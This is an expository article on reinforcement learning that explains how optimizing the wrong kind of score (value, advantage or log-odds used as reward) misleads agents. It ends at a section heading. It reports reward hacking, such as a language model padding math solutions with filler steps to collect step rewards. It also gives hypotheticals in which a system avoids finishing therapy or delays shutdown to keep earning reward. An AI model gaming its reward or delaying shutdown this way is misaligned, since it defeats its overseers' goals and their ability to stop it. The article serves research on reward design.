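# Optimizing a learned score as the wrong kind of quantity

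## What do reward, value, advantage, probability and rank each measure?

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on math problems. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for each step of its written solution. A second model scored each step for correctness, and that score set the step's reward. The small model learned to append steps that contained a single word, such as "ready" or "nothing". Each of these steps earned only 0.12 or 0.13, but one padded solution collected 146.42 in total, while a correct answer alone earns 1.

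A step score estimates whether the reasoning is correct. Reinforcement learning sums these scores over the whole solution, which causes trouble because a sum of positive scores grows with the number of steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a related case, in which summing step rewards pushed a model toward general thinking steps at the expense of solving the problem.

Trained models output many numbers for which higher looks better, such as rewards, forecasts of future rewards, comparisons between actions, probabilities, and positions in a ranking. Here, a score is any such number, and an optimizer is anything that picks behavior to make a number large. Reinforcement learning is an optimizer, as is a planner or a search that generates a hundred answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each optimizer performs a particular operation on its score, and that operation makes sense only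 for some kinds of score. A substitution occurs when someone gives an optimizer a different kind of score from the one its operation requires.

One kind of score is easy to substitute for another because the models that produce them can have similar structures. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with a score learned from people's judgments (RLHF), compares a model that predicts whether an answer will turn out correct with one that forecasts future reward. The two can share a base network and have output layers of the same size. They differ in what they predict and where their training targets come from, but neither difference is visible in the number they output.

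### Reward and return

Reinforcement learning breaks behavior into steps. At each step, an agent is in a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. An episode is one run from beginning to end. The end is formally an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives zero reward.

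An example with three states, Start, Door and Goal, is enough to distinguish the quantities. From Start, the agent can stay or go forward to Door. From Door, it can stay, go back to Start or go forward to Goal. Entering Goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and every move has a fixed outcome.

The reward, r, is the payment for a single step. The return, G, is the sum of the rewards over an episode, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

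G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight from Start to Goal gets 0 on its first move and 10 on its second, for a return of 0.9 × 10 = 9. An agent that first wastes one move gets 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a technical overview of the field, gives two reasons for discounting. It keeps the return finite when an interaction could go on forever, and it puts more weight on early rewards, so the agent tends to reach its goal sooner. A discount factor of 0.9 can also be interpreted as a one in ten probability that the interaction ends at each step.

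Rewards are meant to be added up over time, so a reward of 10 represents an amount, and so does a reward of 0. An agent that can prolong the episode collects the reward for each extra step, however small.

### Value and advantage

Value is a forecast of return. The value of a state, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect from s onward under a given policy:

V(s) = E[G | the agent starts in s and follows the policy]

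The Q-value does the same for a state together with a first action. It is the return to expect if the agent takes action a now and follows the policy afterward:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γV(s′)]

where s′ is the next state. Under the best policy, the value of a state equals the highest Q-value available there, and this is enough to solve the small example by hand. Nothing follows Goal, so V(Goal) = 0. At Door, going forward pays 10 and ends the episode. Staying or going back only postpones the same payment, so forward is best and V(Door) = 10. From Start the best move is forward to Door, which pays nothing now and leads to a state worth 10 one step later: V(Start) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.

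The advantage of an action is what remains after subtracting the value of the state:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Staying at Door gives no reward and leaves the agent at Door one step later, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and its advantage is −1. Going back leads to Start, which has a value of 9, so its Q-value is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 and its advantage is −1.9. Staying at Start also has a Q-value of 8.1, but its advantage is −0.9 because Start has a lower value than Door.

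| State | Action | Reward now | Q-value | Value of the state | Advantage | Rank within the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | forward | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Start | stay | 0 | 8.1 | 9 | −0.9 | 2 |
| Door | forward | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Door | stay | 0 | 9 | 10 | −1 | 2 |
| Door | back | 0 | 8.1 | 10 | −1.9 | 3 |

Q-values and advantages are made for comparing actions within one state, and comparing them across states misleads. Staying at Door wastes a move, yet it has the same Q-value of 9 as going forward from Start, which is the best move available there. An advantage of 0 marks the best action in every state, but advantages don't show which state is better to be in.

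These advantages measure how far each action's expected return falls below that of the best action, so none of them is above 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) uses this version, called the optimal advantage. Most training algorithms instead compare each action with the policy's own average behavior. If an agent flips a fair coin between forward and stay in both states, its value at Door satisfies V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9 × V, which gives about 9.09. Going forward then has an advantage of +0.91 and staying has one of −0.91. Averaged over the agent's own choices, these advantages are always zero.

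The coin-flipping agent also shows that value depends on the policy as well as the state. The value of Door is 10 for an agent that always goes forward and 9.09 for the coin-flipping agent, although the reward for going forward at Door is 10 for both.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among practical pitfalls. In the example, the two differ at Door, where arriving gives a reward of 0 but the position has a value of 10. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) makes the same distinction in terms of goals. Reward expresses terminal goals, which are things wanted for themselves, while value also covers instrumental goals, which are things wanted for what they lead to. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may love vegetables, or may dislike them but care about health, and an observer can't tell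 which from the choice alone.

### Probability, log-odds and preference scores

A probability of success is the chance that an episode ends well, and it can also be a value. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give the standard example of a game with a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return in that game equals the probability of winning.

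Such a number doesn't depend on how quickly the agent reaches the goal. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a small grid world in which, without discounting, every action in every state has a Q-value of 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. The agent then can't use the Q-values to choose where to go next. In the Start, Door and Goal example, setting γ = 1 likewise makes all five Q-values in the table 10, and the probability of eventually reaching Goal is 1 whatever the agent does first, provided it acts well afterward.

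Log-odds are a probability p on another scale:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, 0.9 has about 2.2, and 0.99 has about 4.6. Probabilities serve as weights in an average over outcomes. Log-odds are convenient for combining evidence, because independent pieces of evidence add. Optimizing one instead of the other keeps the order of any two predictions but changes how much an improvement counts. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 increases the probability by less than a quarter as much as going from 0.5 to 0.9 (0.09 versus 0.4), but it increases the log-odds by slightly more (about 2.4 versus 2.2).

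Most reward models in RLHF output something close to log-odds. They learn from pairs of answers, with a label for the one that a person preferred, and they rest on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring item i to item j a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

The difference sᵢ − sⱼ is thus the log-odds that i wins the comparison. A gap of 2.2 means i has a 90 percent chance of winning. A single score means nothing on its own because, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged.

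The same textbook compares this preference model with other learned scorers that a language-model developer is likely to have. An outcome reward model gives, at each token (a word or piece of a word), the probability that the finished answer will be correct. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution, not only the final answer. Its labels record whether the step is correct, but a correct step may not be on the right path to a solution. A value function predicts the remaining reward under the current policy. All of these models can score the same half-finished solution, and their scores may well differ without any of them being wrong. For example, a correct but pointless step should get a high process score but barely change a forecast of the final result.

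Reward and value sometimes coincide. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) starts from the usual RLHF setup, in which the only reward arrives with the last token and the discount factor γ is 1. The return from every unfinished prefix of an answer is then the final reward. A reward model that has learned to predict its own final score from a prefix therefore works as a value function, and the paper uses it as one. With intermediate rewards or γ below 1, a prefix's value is no longer simply the expected final score.

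### Utility and rank

A utility is a number for an outcome, u(x), chosen so that its expected value ranks gambles. If outcome x has probability p(x), the gamble's worth is the sum of p(x)u(x) over all outcomes, and the gamble with the larger sum is better. Utilities are designed to be averaged over chance and don't account for time. In Knox's list of equivalent terms across fields, utility theory has a counterpart for the return of a whole episode but none for the reward of a single step.

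An example from the same slides shows how much the size of a utility matters. A self-driving car can complete its trip (return 10), stay parked (0) or crash (−50). These returns rank the outcomes as any sensible person would. But a gamble with a 90 percent chance of completing the trip and a 10 percent chance of crashing has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the car would take it, while people would stay parked. If a crash counts as −100, the gamble's expected return is −1 and the car stays parked, though the order of the outcomes has not changed.

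A rank records only that one item comes before another, not how far apart they are, so the only thing to do with ranks is compare them. At Door, the Q-value drops by 1 from the first-ranked action to the second and by 0.9 from the second to the third, and neither figure can be recovered from the ranks. Statisticians have a general rule for such cases. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) traces it to the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who argued for using only statistics that do not depend on an arbitrary choice between equally legitimate ways of assigning the numbers, such as inches or centimeters for length. Optimizers face a version of the same restriction, in that what an optimizer does with a score determines which changes to the score leave the best behavior the same.

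### Substitution and estimation error

Learned scores are also often inaccurate. Estimation error, the gap between a learned score and the quantity it should match, is a different fault from a substitution and has different remedies. More data or a larger model may shrink an estimation error, but neither will turn a value into a reward.

An optimizer can misbehave because its score is inaccurate or because the score is the wrong kind of quantity to optimize. The fault is the kind of quantity if the optimizer would still misbehave with a perfectly accurate score of the same kind. Suppose an agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, and its learned Q-value for staying at Door is 10.5 when the true value is 9. The agent will stay at Door forever. With the correct value, it would leave, so the fault is estimation error.

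Marklund and colleagues give an example with the opposite answer. It also has three states: a common state that takes a long time to leave, an instrumental state with a reward of −1 per visit, and a terminal goal that gives a large reward and returns the agent to the common state. People compare short stretches of behavior by considering what each will lead to, but a standard learning method fits a reward function to their choices as though only immediate reward had mattered. With unlimited data and comparisons that link all the states, the learned score equals the value function up to a constant, with no estimation error. Yet once the terminal reward is large enough, a policy that maximizes this score stays in the instrumental state forever and receives −1 per step, the worst possible average.

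Substituting one quantity for another can be harmless. Knox and colleagues prove that using the exact optimal advantage as a reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. In the table, an agent that treats advantages as rewards can get a total of at most 0, which it reaches by going forward every time. A learned approximation of the advantage can still lead the agent astray, and by the test question that damage counts as estimation error. But the error matters because of the substitution. If someone adds 2 to every advantage in the table, an agent that only compares actions behaves as before, but an agent that adds up advantages now does better by never entering Goal. Staying at Door gives it 1 per step, for a total of 10 with γ = 0.9, while going through gives it 2 once and ends the episode.

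The padded solutions are harder to classify because the answer depends on what the step scorer was meant to measure. Gao and colleagues conclude that their scorer could not recognize meaningless repetition as poor work. If its job is to judge whether a step helps, the low positive scores were estimation errors. But if its job is to detect mistakes, a perfect scorer would rate a step that says only "ready" higher than 0.12, because the step contains no mistake, and padding would be rewarded more than it was. The test question therefore can't be answered until the quantity is fully described, and for values that description includes the policy. A forecast of 9.09 at Door is exact for the agent that flips coins, but it becomes an estimation error as soon as training teaches that agent to walk through.

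## Which changes to a score leave the best behavior unchanged?

Adding 2 to every advantage in the Start, Door and Goal example misleads an agent that sums advantages, but not one that only compares them. In general, substituting one quantity for another is harmless exactly when the difference between them doesn't change the optimizer's choice.

Which changes those are depends on what the optimizer does with its score. Four kinds of optimizer are enough to show the pattern:

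- A one-step picker takes the action with the highest score in the current state.
- An expected-utility maximizer chooses once among gambles, averaging the scores of each gamble's outcomes by their probabilities.
- Reinforcement learning with fixed-length episodes adds up scores over a number of steps that the agent cannot influence.
- Reinforcement learning with variable-length episodes adds up scores until the episode ends, and the agent's actions affect when that happens.

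The table shows how five changes to the score affect the best choice. "Same" means the best choice never changes, and "can differ" means it changes in some cases.

| Change to the score | One-step picker | Expected-utility maximizer | Reinforcement learning, fixed length | Reinforcement learning, variable length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a positive number | same | same | same | same |
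| Add one constant everywhere | same | same | same | can differ |
| Add a constant that depends on the current state | same | same | can differ | can differ |
| Apply any increasing function | same | can differ | can differ | can differ |
| Add potential-based shaping | can differ | same, if outcomes are whole episodes from one start and the potential is zero at the end | same, if the potential is zero at the end | same, if the potential is zero at the end |

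Multiplying a score by a positive number multiplies every sum and average of that score by the same number, so their order stays the same. This leaves the best behavior unchanged only if the optimizer maximizes the score alone. Some algorithms add a bonus for random behavior to the return, so doubling the rewards halves the bonus's relative weight.

The one-step picker uses only the order of the scores within a state. Any change that keeps this order leaves its choices the same, including adding a different constant in each state.

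### Constants and the end of the episode

Suppose someone adds a constant k to every reward. In an episode of n steps, the return grows by

k + γk + … + γⁿ⁻¹k = k(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ)

or by nk if γ = 1. When n is fixed, every policy receives the same extra amount and the best policy stays the best. When the agent can influence n, the extra amount depends on its behavior. A positive constant favors long episodes and a negative one favors short episodes.

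At Door, with γ = 0.9, going forward returns 10 + k, while staying forever returns k/(1 − 0.9) = 10k. Staying is better once k exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. A constant of 1 therefore leaves the best action unchanged, but with a constant of 2 the agent gets 20 for staying and 12 for going forward.

Adding a negative constant to every reward can make ending the episode early the best choice. Suppose Start also had an exit that ended the episode with a reward of 0. The agent should ignore it, since walking to Goal returns 9. After subtracting 11 from every reward, the exit returns −11 and walking to Goal returns −11 + 0.9 × (10 − 11) = −11.9, so the agent should take the exit.

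The problem arises because the agent stops receiving the constant when the episode ends. If the agent keeps receiving it in the absorbing state, the constant adds the same total to every return, no matter when the episode ends. With a constant of 2, leaving Door then returns 12 + 0.9 × 20 = 30 and staying returns 20, so the gap is 10, the same as without the constant.

This matters for scores learned from human comparisons, where the constant is arbitrary. Knox and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why researchers who learn rewards from preferences often give every task a fixed length.

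Adding a constant that depends on the state can change the best behavior even when the episode length is fixed. Suppose an episode always lasts three moves and starts at Door, and an agent that reaches Goal early waits there without reward. If someone adds 2 to every move made from Door, leaving at once returns 12, while staying twice and leaving on the last move returns 2 + 1.8 + 0.81 × 12 = 13.52. The bonus is the same for every action at Door, so it doesn't change how their immediate rewards compare, but the agent collects it more often by staying there.

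### Potential-based shaping

Designers often add rewards to guide an agent toward a distant goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes an early example from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

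In Klassen's simplified version, each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100, without discounting. Adding 3 to each step toward the goal makes that step worth 2, while a step away is still worth −1. Each round trip then adds 1 to the total, so an agent that keeps repeating them can collect more than 100. Subtracting 3 for each step away fixes this, because a round trip then totals −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

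Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this remedy. Choose any function Φ(s) of the state, known as the potential, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that the original and the shaped rewards have the same optimal policies. Ng and colleagues' proof, as Klassen presents it, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides of the equation that defines the optimal Q-values. A different proof, which also shows why the end of the episode matters, adds up the shaping rewards over an episode. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted shaping rewards are:

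- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Everything cancels except γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). The same cancellation happens for any number of steps n, so the shaped return G′ is

G′ = G + γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it has not yet acted when the episode starts. The other term, γⁿΦ(sₙ), is zero if the potential of the final state is zero. In an episode that never ends, it goes to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Every policy's expected return from s₀ then changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). Policies therefore keep their order, and a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reach the absorbing state.

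The condition on the final state is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two terminal states. The reward is 0 for entering the first and 100 for entering the second, so the agent should choose the second. The designer gives the first state a potential of 1,000, the second a potential of 10, and the state before them a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are then 1,000γ for the first and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent wrongly chooses the first whenever γ is above 10/99. With γ = 0.9, those rewards are 900 and 109.

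Grześ solves this by counting the potential as zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if it stops only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Omitting the shaping reward on the last step doesn't solve the problem, because the sum then ends with the potential of the second-to-last state, which the agent can also influence.

Adding a constant k to the score at every step is a special case of shaping, with a potential of −k/(1 − γ) in every state. For k = 2 and γ = 0.9, the potential is −20, and each step adds 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. If episodes never end, the theorem applies and the constant leaves the best behavior unchanged. If the agent can enter Goal, the theorem requires a potential of 0 there, but the constant gives it −20. This leaves a penalty of 20 × 0.9ⁿ for finishing after n steps, which the agent can shrink by finishing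 later and avoid by never finishing.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any change other than positive scaling or a potential-based one can lead to a worse policy unless we assume more about the environment. A fixed episode length is one such assumption, and it makes adding a constant safe in the third column of the table.

Shaping is useful because it can change which action a one-step picker chooses. At Start, going forward and staying both have a reward of 0, so a picker that uses only the reward ranks them equally. With the optimal value as the potential, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 for going forward and 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 for staying. These are the advantages from the earlier table, which is why the exact optimal advantage works as a reward.

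In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that shaping rewards have the same effect on a learner as setting its initial Q-values from the potential. An agent trained either way makes the same updates throughout learning.

### Increasing functions and utility

An increasing function keeps the order of individual scores, but it can change the order of their sums. Suppose one two-step episode gives rewards of 0 and then 10, and another gives 4 and then 4. Without discounting, the first is better, by 10 to 8. If someone replaces each reward by its square root, the second is better, by 4 to about 3.16. This reversal happens even though the episodes have the same length and involve no chance. Applying the square root to each episode's total instead would have left the best behavior unchanged, because without chance events it depends only on the order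 of the totals.

When outcomes depend on chance, the order of the totals no longer determines the best behavior. Suppose an expected-utility maximizer must choose between a certain score of 20 and a coin flip between 100 and 1. The coin flip averages 50.5, so the maximizer takes it. If each score is replaced by its natural logarithm, the certain option scores about 3.0 and the coin flip averages (4.6 + 0)/2 = 2.3, so the maximizer takes the certain option. The logarithm keeps the order of 1, 20 and 100, but it makes the step from 1 to 20 larger than the step from 20 to 100.

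The sizes of these steps are meaningful only if something other than the order determines them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern found a way to get them from preferences among gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates it with three holiday destinations, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, in increasing order of preference. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If a traveler is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. On a scale from 1 to 5, Bangkok would have a utility of 4.

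Their theorem says when this procedure works. It requires four things of a person's preferences:

- Completeness: the person can compare any two gambles.
- Transitivity: someone who likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, likes C at least as much as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse their order.

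There is then a utility function u whose expected value ranks all gambles as the person does. Any other such function has the form au + b, with a above 0, so it differs from u only in scale and zero point. Such a change preserves the ranking, because the expected value of au + b is a times the expected value of u, plus b. No other change preserves it, because once two outcomes have their numbers, the person's indifference between gambles fixes all the others. The theorem doesn't apply to people who violate the four conditions, and many people violate independence in a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

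Adding a constant to every utility leaves the best choice unchanged, but adding a constant to every reward can change the best behavior when episodes vary in length. The probabilities in a gamble add up to 1, so the constant shifts every option's expected utility by the same amount. With rewards, the constant is added once per step, so it shifts the total more in longer episodes. In this respect such a reward resembles a length, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* classes as a ratio scale, where converting inches to centimeters is allowed but adding 7 to every length is not. Someone who learns a utility and uses it as the reward at every step therefore also decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the agent gains by prolonging the episode.

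### What training data leave undetermined

If two reward functions would produce the same training data, no amount of that data can show which one a learned score should match. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) identifies which changes to the true reward leave each kind of data the same. It also identifies which changes to a learned reward leave the result of each use the same. The data are sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result of that use the same.

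The table gives their main results for unlimited data. It leaves out changes to the rewards of moves that cannot occur or that the agent can never reach.

| Training data | Changes that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact return of each whole episode | Shaping with zero potential in every starting state |
| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with equal potential in every starting state |
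| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behavior | None |
| Error-free comparisons of any stretches of behavior | Positive scaling and, in some environments, any increasing function that keeps zero at zero |
| Preferences among gambles over whole episodes | Positive scaling, and shaping with equal potential in every starting state |
| Demonstrations by an agent that favors better actions but sometimes takes worse ones | Shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible next states without changing its average |
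| Demonstrations by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states the agent visits |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones. A person who never makes mistakes reveals only which stretch is better. If people make more mistakes when two stretches are close in value, the frequency of their mistakes also reveals how far apart the stretches are. The Bradley-Terry model uses the same assumption. Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

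The entry "None" also depends on letting people compare stretches of different lengths, including a single move with no move. Knox and colleagues assume stretches of equal length, as is common. A constant added to every reward then changes both sides of each comparison equally and cancels out. Comparing short stretches with long ones would determine the constant, at least if people judge stretches by the rewards they contain.

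Finding an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from is the use that allows the most changes to the score. Scaling, shaping and moving reward between next states all leave the optimal policies unchanged, so nearly all the data in the table are sufficient for this use. Error-free comparisons are the exception, because someone who always picks the better of two outcomes reveals that 100 beats 20 and 20 beats 1, but not whether a coin flip between 100 and 1 beats a guaranteed 20.

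In other uses of a score, fewer changes leave behavior the same. If an agent chooses actions at random, with higher probability for those with a higher advantage, doubling the rewards makes its choices less random. Its designer therefore needs to know the scale of the reward, which can't be determined from preferences among gambles.

Using a learned reward in a new environment is even riskier. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability and has a reward of 4 in both cases. A reward of 1,004 for one state and −996 for the other has the same average, so demonstrations cannot rule it out. If the action always leads to the second state in the new environment, its learned reward there is −996. Skalse and colleagues prove that such changes can give an action any expected reward in any state where its transition probabilities differ between the two environments. The proof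 requires a reward that depends on the next state, so a designer can prevent this failure by learning a reward that depends only on the current state and action. Shaping doesn't cause this problem, because the shaping rewards cancel out regardless of the transition probabilities.

All of these results assume that the learning algorithm correctly models how people produce their data. This assumption fails in the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues, where the learned score differs from the reward by more than any change in the table allows.

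## What happens when a value estimate is paid out as a reward?

A value estimate is a forecast of all the reward still to come. If a designer gives the agent that forecast as its reward at every step, the agent collects the same future reward repeatedly for as long as it delays earning it. It should therefore go to a promising state and stay there, because finishing the task would end the rewards.

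In the Start, Door and Goal example, suppose the designer replaces the reward with the exact value of the agent's current state, which is 9 at Start, 10 at Door and 0 at Goal. An agent that goes forward from Door collects 10 for its step there and nothing afterward. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays forever collects

10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.81 × 10 + … = 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100

From Start, the plan with the highest total is to walk to Door and stop, which gives 9 + 0.9 × 100 = 99. This plan's true return is 0, but walking through to Goal would return 9. Every value in the calculation is correct for the best policy, so estimation error is not the cause.

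Updating the values to match the agent's new behavior would not help. An agent that stops at Door has a true return of 0, so its updated values are 0 everywhere, and going forward still scores no higher than stopping.

A designer might instead reward the agent with a mix of (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value of the current state. Going forward from Door then gives (1 − β) × 10 + β × 10 = 10, whatever β is. Staying gives 10β per step, or 100β in total, so the agent stays once β exceeds 0.1. In general, the threshold is 1 − γ, so a smaller β is enough to stop an agent from finishing if it puts more weight on later rewards. With γ = 0.99, the threshold is 0.01.

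### Paying for changes in value

The designer can fix this by keeping the true reward and adding the discounted change in value. This is potential-based shaping with the value as the potential. The rewards then equal the advantages from the earlier table, which are 0 for going forward from Door and −1 for each step of staying, so the agent goes forward.

The true reward must stay in the sum. Without it, going forward gives −10 at once, and staying forever gives −1 per step, which also totals −10. The changes in value cancel out over any episode, so alone they give the agent no reason to choose one plan over another.

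*ViStep-RL* (2026), which trains agents on long visual tasks, includes a proof that only differences of this kind avoid paying for loops. Let F(φ, ψ) be the payment for moving from progress level φ to level ψ, without discounting, and suppose that every loop pays zero in total. The loop from 0 to φ to ψ and back to 0 then pays nothing, and neither does the loop from 0 to ψ and back. Subtracting one total from the other leaves

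F(φ, ψ) = F(0, ψ) − F(0, φ)

so the payment is the change in a single function of progress.

Giving the agent its progress level as the reward at each step breaks this rule. Suppose the final answer counts for 20 percent of progress. An agent that gathers all the other evidence in its first step and never answers earns a reward of 0.8 per step. An agent that advances steadily and answers on the last step averages just over 0.5 per step. The totals are 8 and 5.5 over 10 steps, and 80 and 50.5 over 100 steps. The advantage of not answering therefore grows with the length of the task.

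### How a small mixture produces the worst policy

Marklund and colleagues study mixtures of reward and value in a task that never ends, where the agent maximizes its average reward per step. The value V* of a state is then the total reward, above or below that average, that the best policy collects by starting there. They say that a learned or hand-written reward r̂ conflates reward and value if

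c·r̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV*

for some positive c, some constant k and some β above 0 and up to 1. They call β the degree of conflation. The scale c and the constant k make no difference to the best policy in a task that never ends.

Their example is the loop from the common state through the instrumental state to the terminal goal and back, with rewards of 0, −1 and M. An agent trying to leave the common state succeeds with probability ε at each step, and it can stay in the instrumental state indefinitely.

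With M = 20 and ε = 1/100, a round trip lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 20 − 1 = 19. Moving on earns 19/102, or about 0.19, per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns −1 per step.

Suppose that r̂ is correct except that it assigns a reward of 1 to the instrumental state. A round trip earns 21 under this proxy, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there and gets the worst possible true average. Any proxy reward above about 0.2 in the instrumental state has the same effect. The agent can spend at most about one step in 102 at the terminal goal, but it can spend nearly all its time in the instrumental state, so a small error there outweighs a large reward at the goal.

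This proxy corresponds to a small degree of conflation. If the common state has a value of 0, the terminal goal has a value of about 19.8, and the instrumental state has a value of about 18.6 because it is only one step from the goal. With β = 0.1, the mixed reward is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6 = 0.96 in the instrumental state and 19.98 at the goal, almost the same as the proxy above. The best policy under the mixture switches to staying in the instrumental state at a β of about 0.06.

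As ε goes to zero, that threshold approaches 1/M. A larger reward at the goal makes the agent easier to divert, because it also raises the value of the state just before the goal. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximizes the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two properties that make an environment vulnerable:

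- It has states with high reward that the agent cannot visit often.
- It has states with high value that the agent can visit often, but whose rewards are well below average.

Removing the delay in the common state shows how much the first property matters. With ε = 1 and M = 20, a round trip takes three steps. The agent then keeps moving even if the proxy is the value function itself, because under the proxy moving on earns about 6.67 per step and staying earns about 6.33.

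The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that learned rewards in practice are exact mixtures of this kind. They do offer hypothetical cases with the same structure. In one, an AI therapist treats obsessive compulsive disorder by having patients resist a compulsion briefly, and then for longer. If the learned reward is positive for each short success, and a cured patient stops coming, the system gets more reward by never moving past the short exercises. In another, people want a system to shut down, and the learned reward is positive for steps toward shutdown. The system then gets more reward by staying on so it can keep taking those steps.

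### How preference learning produces a value by accident

A designer can use a value as a reward without intending to. Suppose a person compares two single moves from the same state, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′, and judges each by the reward so far plus the value of the state where it ends. The starting state's reward is the same for both moves, so it cancels, and the two judgments differ by V(s₁) − V(s₁′).

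The standard method assumes that the person only added up the rewards of the states in each segment, and therefore treats the same difference as r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). To predict the person's choices correctly, the learned reward must differ between the two states by exactly as much as the value does, so it matches the value function up to a constant.

Suppose the person in the three-state example compares staying in the instrumental state with moving on. The values differ by about 1.2, so under the Bradley-Terry model the person chooses moving on about 77 percent of the time. The standard method then estimates that the goal's reward is 1.2 higher than the instrumental state's, although the true difference is 21. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays in the instrumental state. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is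 only about 1.01 for ε = 1/100.

With longer segments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value, but even a small share of value can cause the damage.

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose learning both quantities at once. Their model scores a segment by its bootstrapped return, the rewards along the way plus the value of the final state:

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_T−1, a_T−1) + V(s_T)

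The learner fits both r and V to the person's choices, then gives only r to the optimizer. Comparing segments that end in the same state helps separate the two, because V cancels and any remaining preference must come from r.

V represents what the person expects to happen next, and those expectations can be wrong. Marklund and Van Roy's theorem assumes that some reward function captures what the person wants over complete, endless futures. It also assumes that the person prefers one segment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Finally, it assumes that the starting point of this imagined future doesn't affect the long-run average. Under these assumptions, some pair of r and V reproduces all the person's choices between segments, and the r in any such pair ranks complete futures as the person does.

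They tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, but one believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The two made different choices as a result, but the method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reach a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from the lowest reward to the highest. Learning was slower when the values were larger and faster when both segments ended in the same state.

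That test favored the method, because the simulated people chose exactly as the model assumed. An error of 0.1 may also be too large. In the three-state example with M = 20 and ε = 1/100, overestimating the instrumental state's reward by about 0.06 on the same scale makes the agent stay there. Still, modeling the value does little harm if people turn out to ignore it, because the learner can set V to zero everywhere and recover the reward as the standard method would.

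### Lingering and circling in experiments

Four well-known cases resemble the prediction. Two involve learned rewards in Atari games, and the other two, a bicycle and a boat race, involve scores that people wrote by hand.

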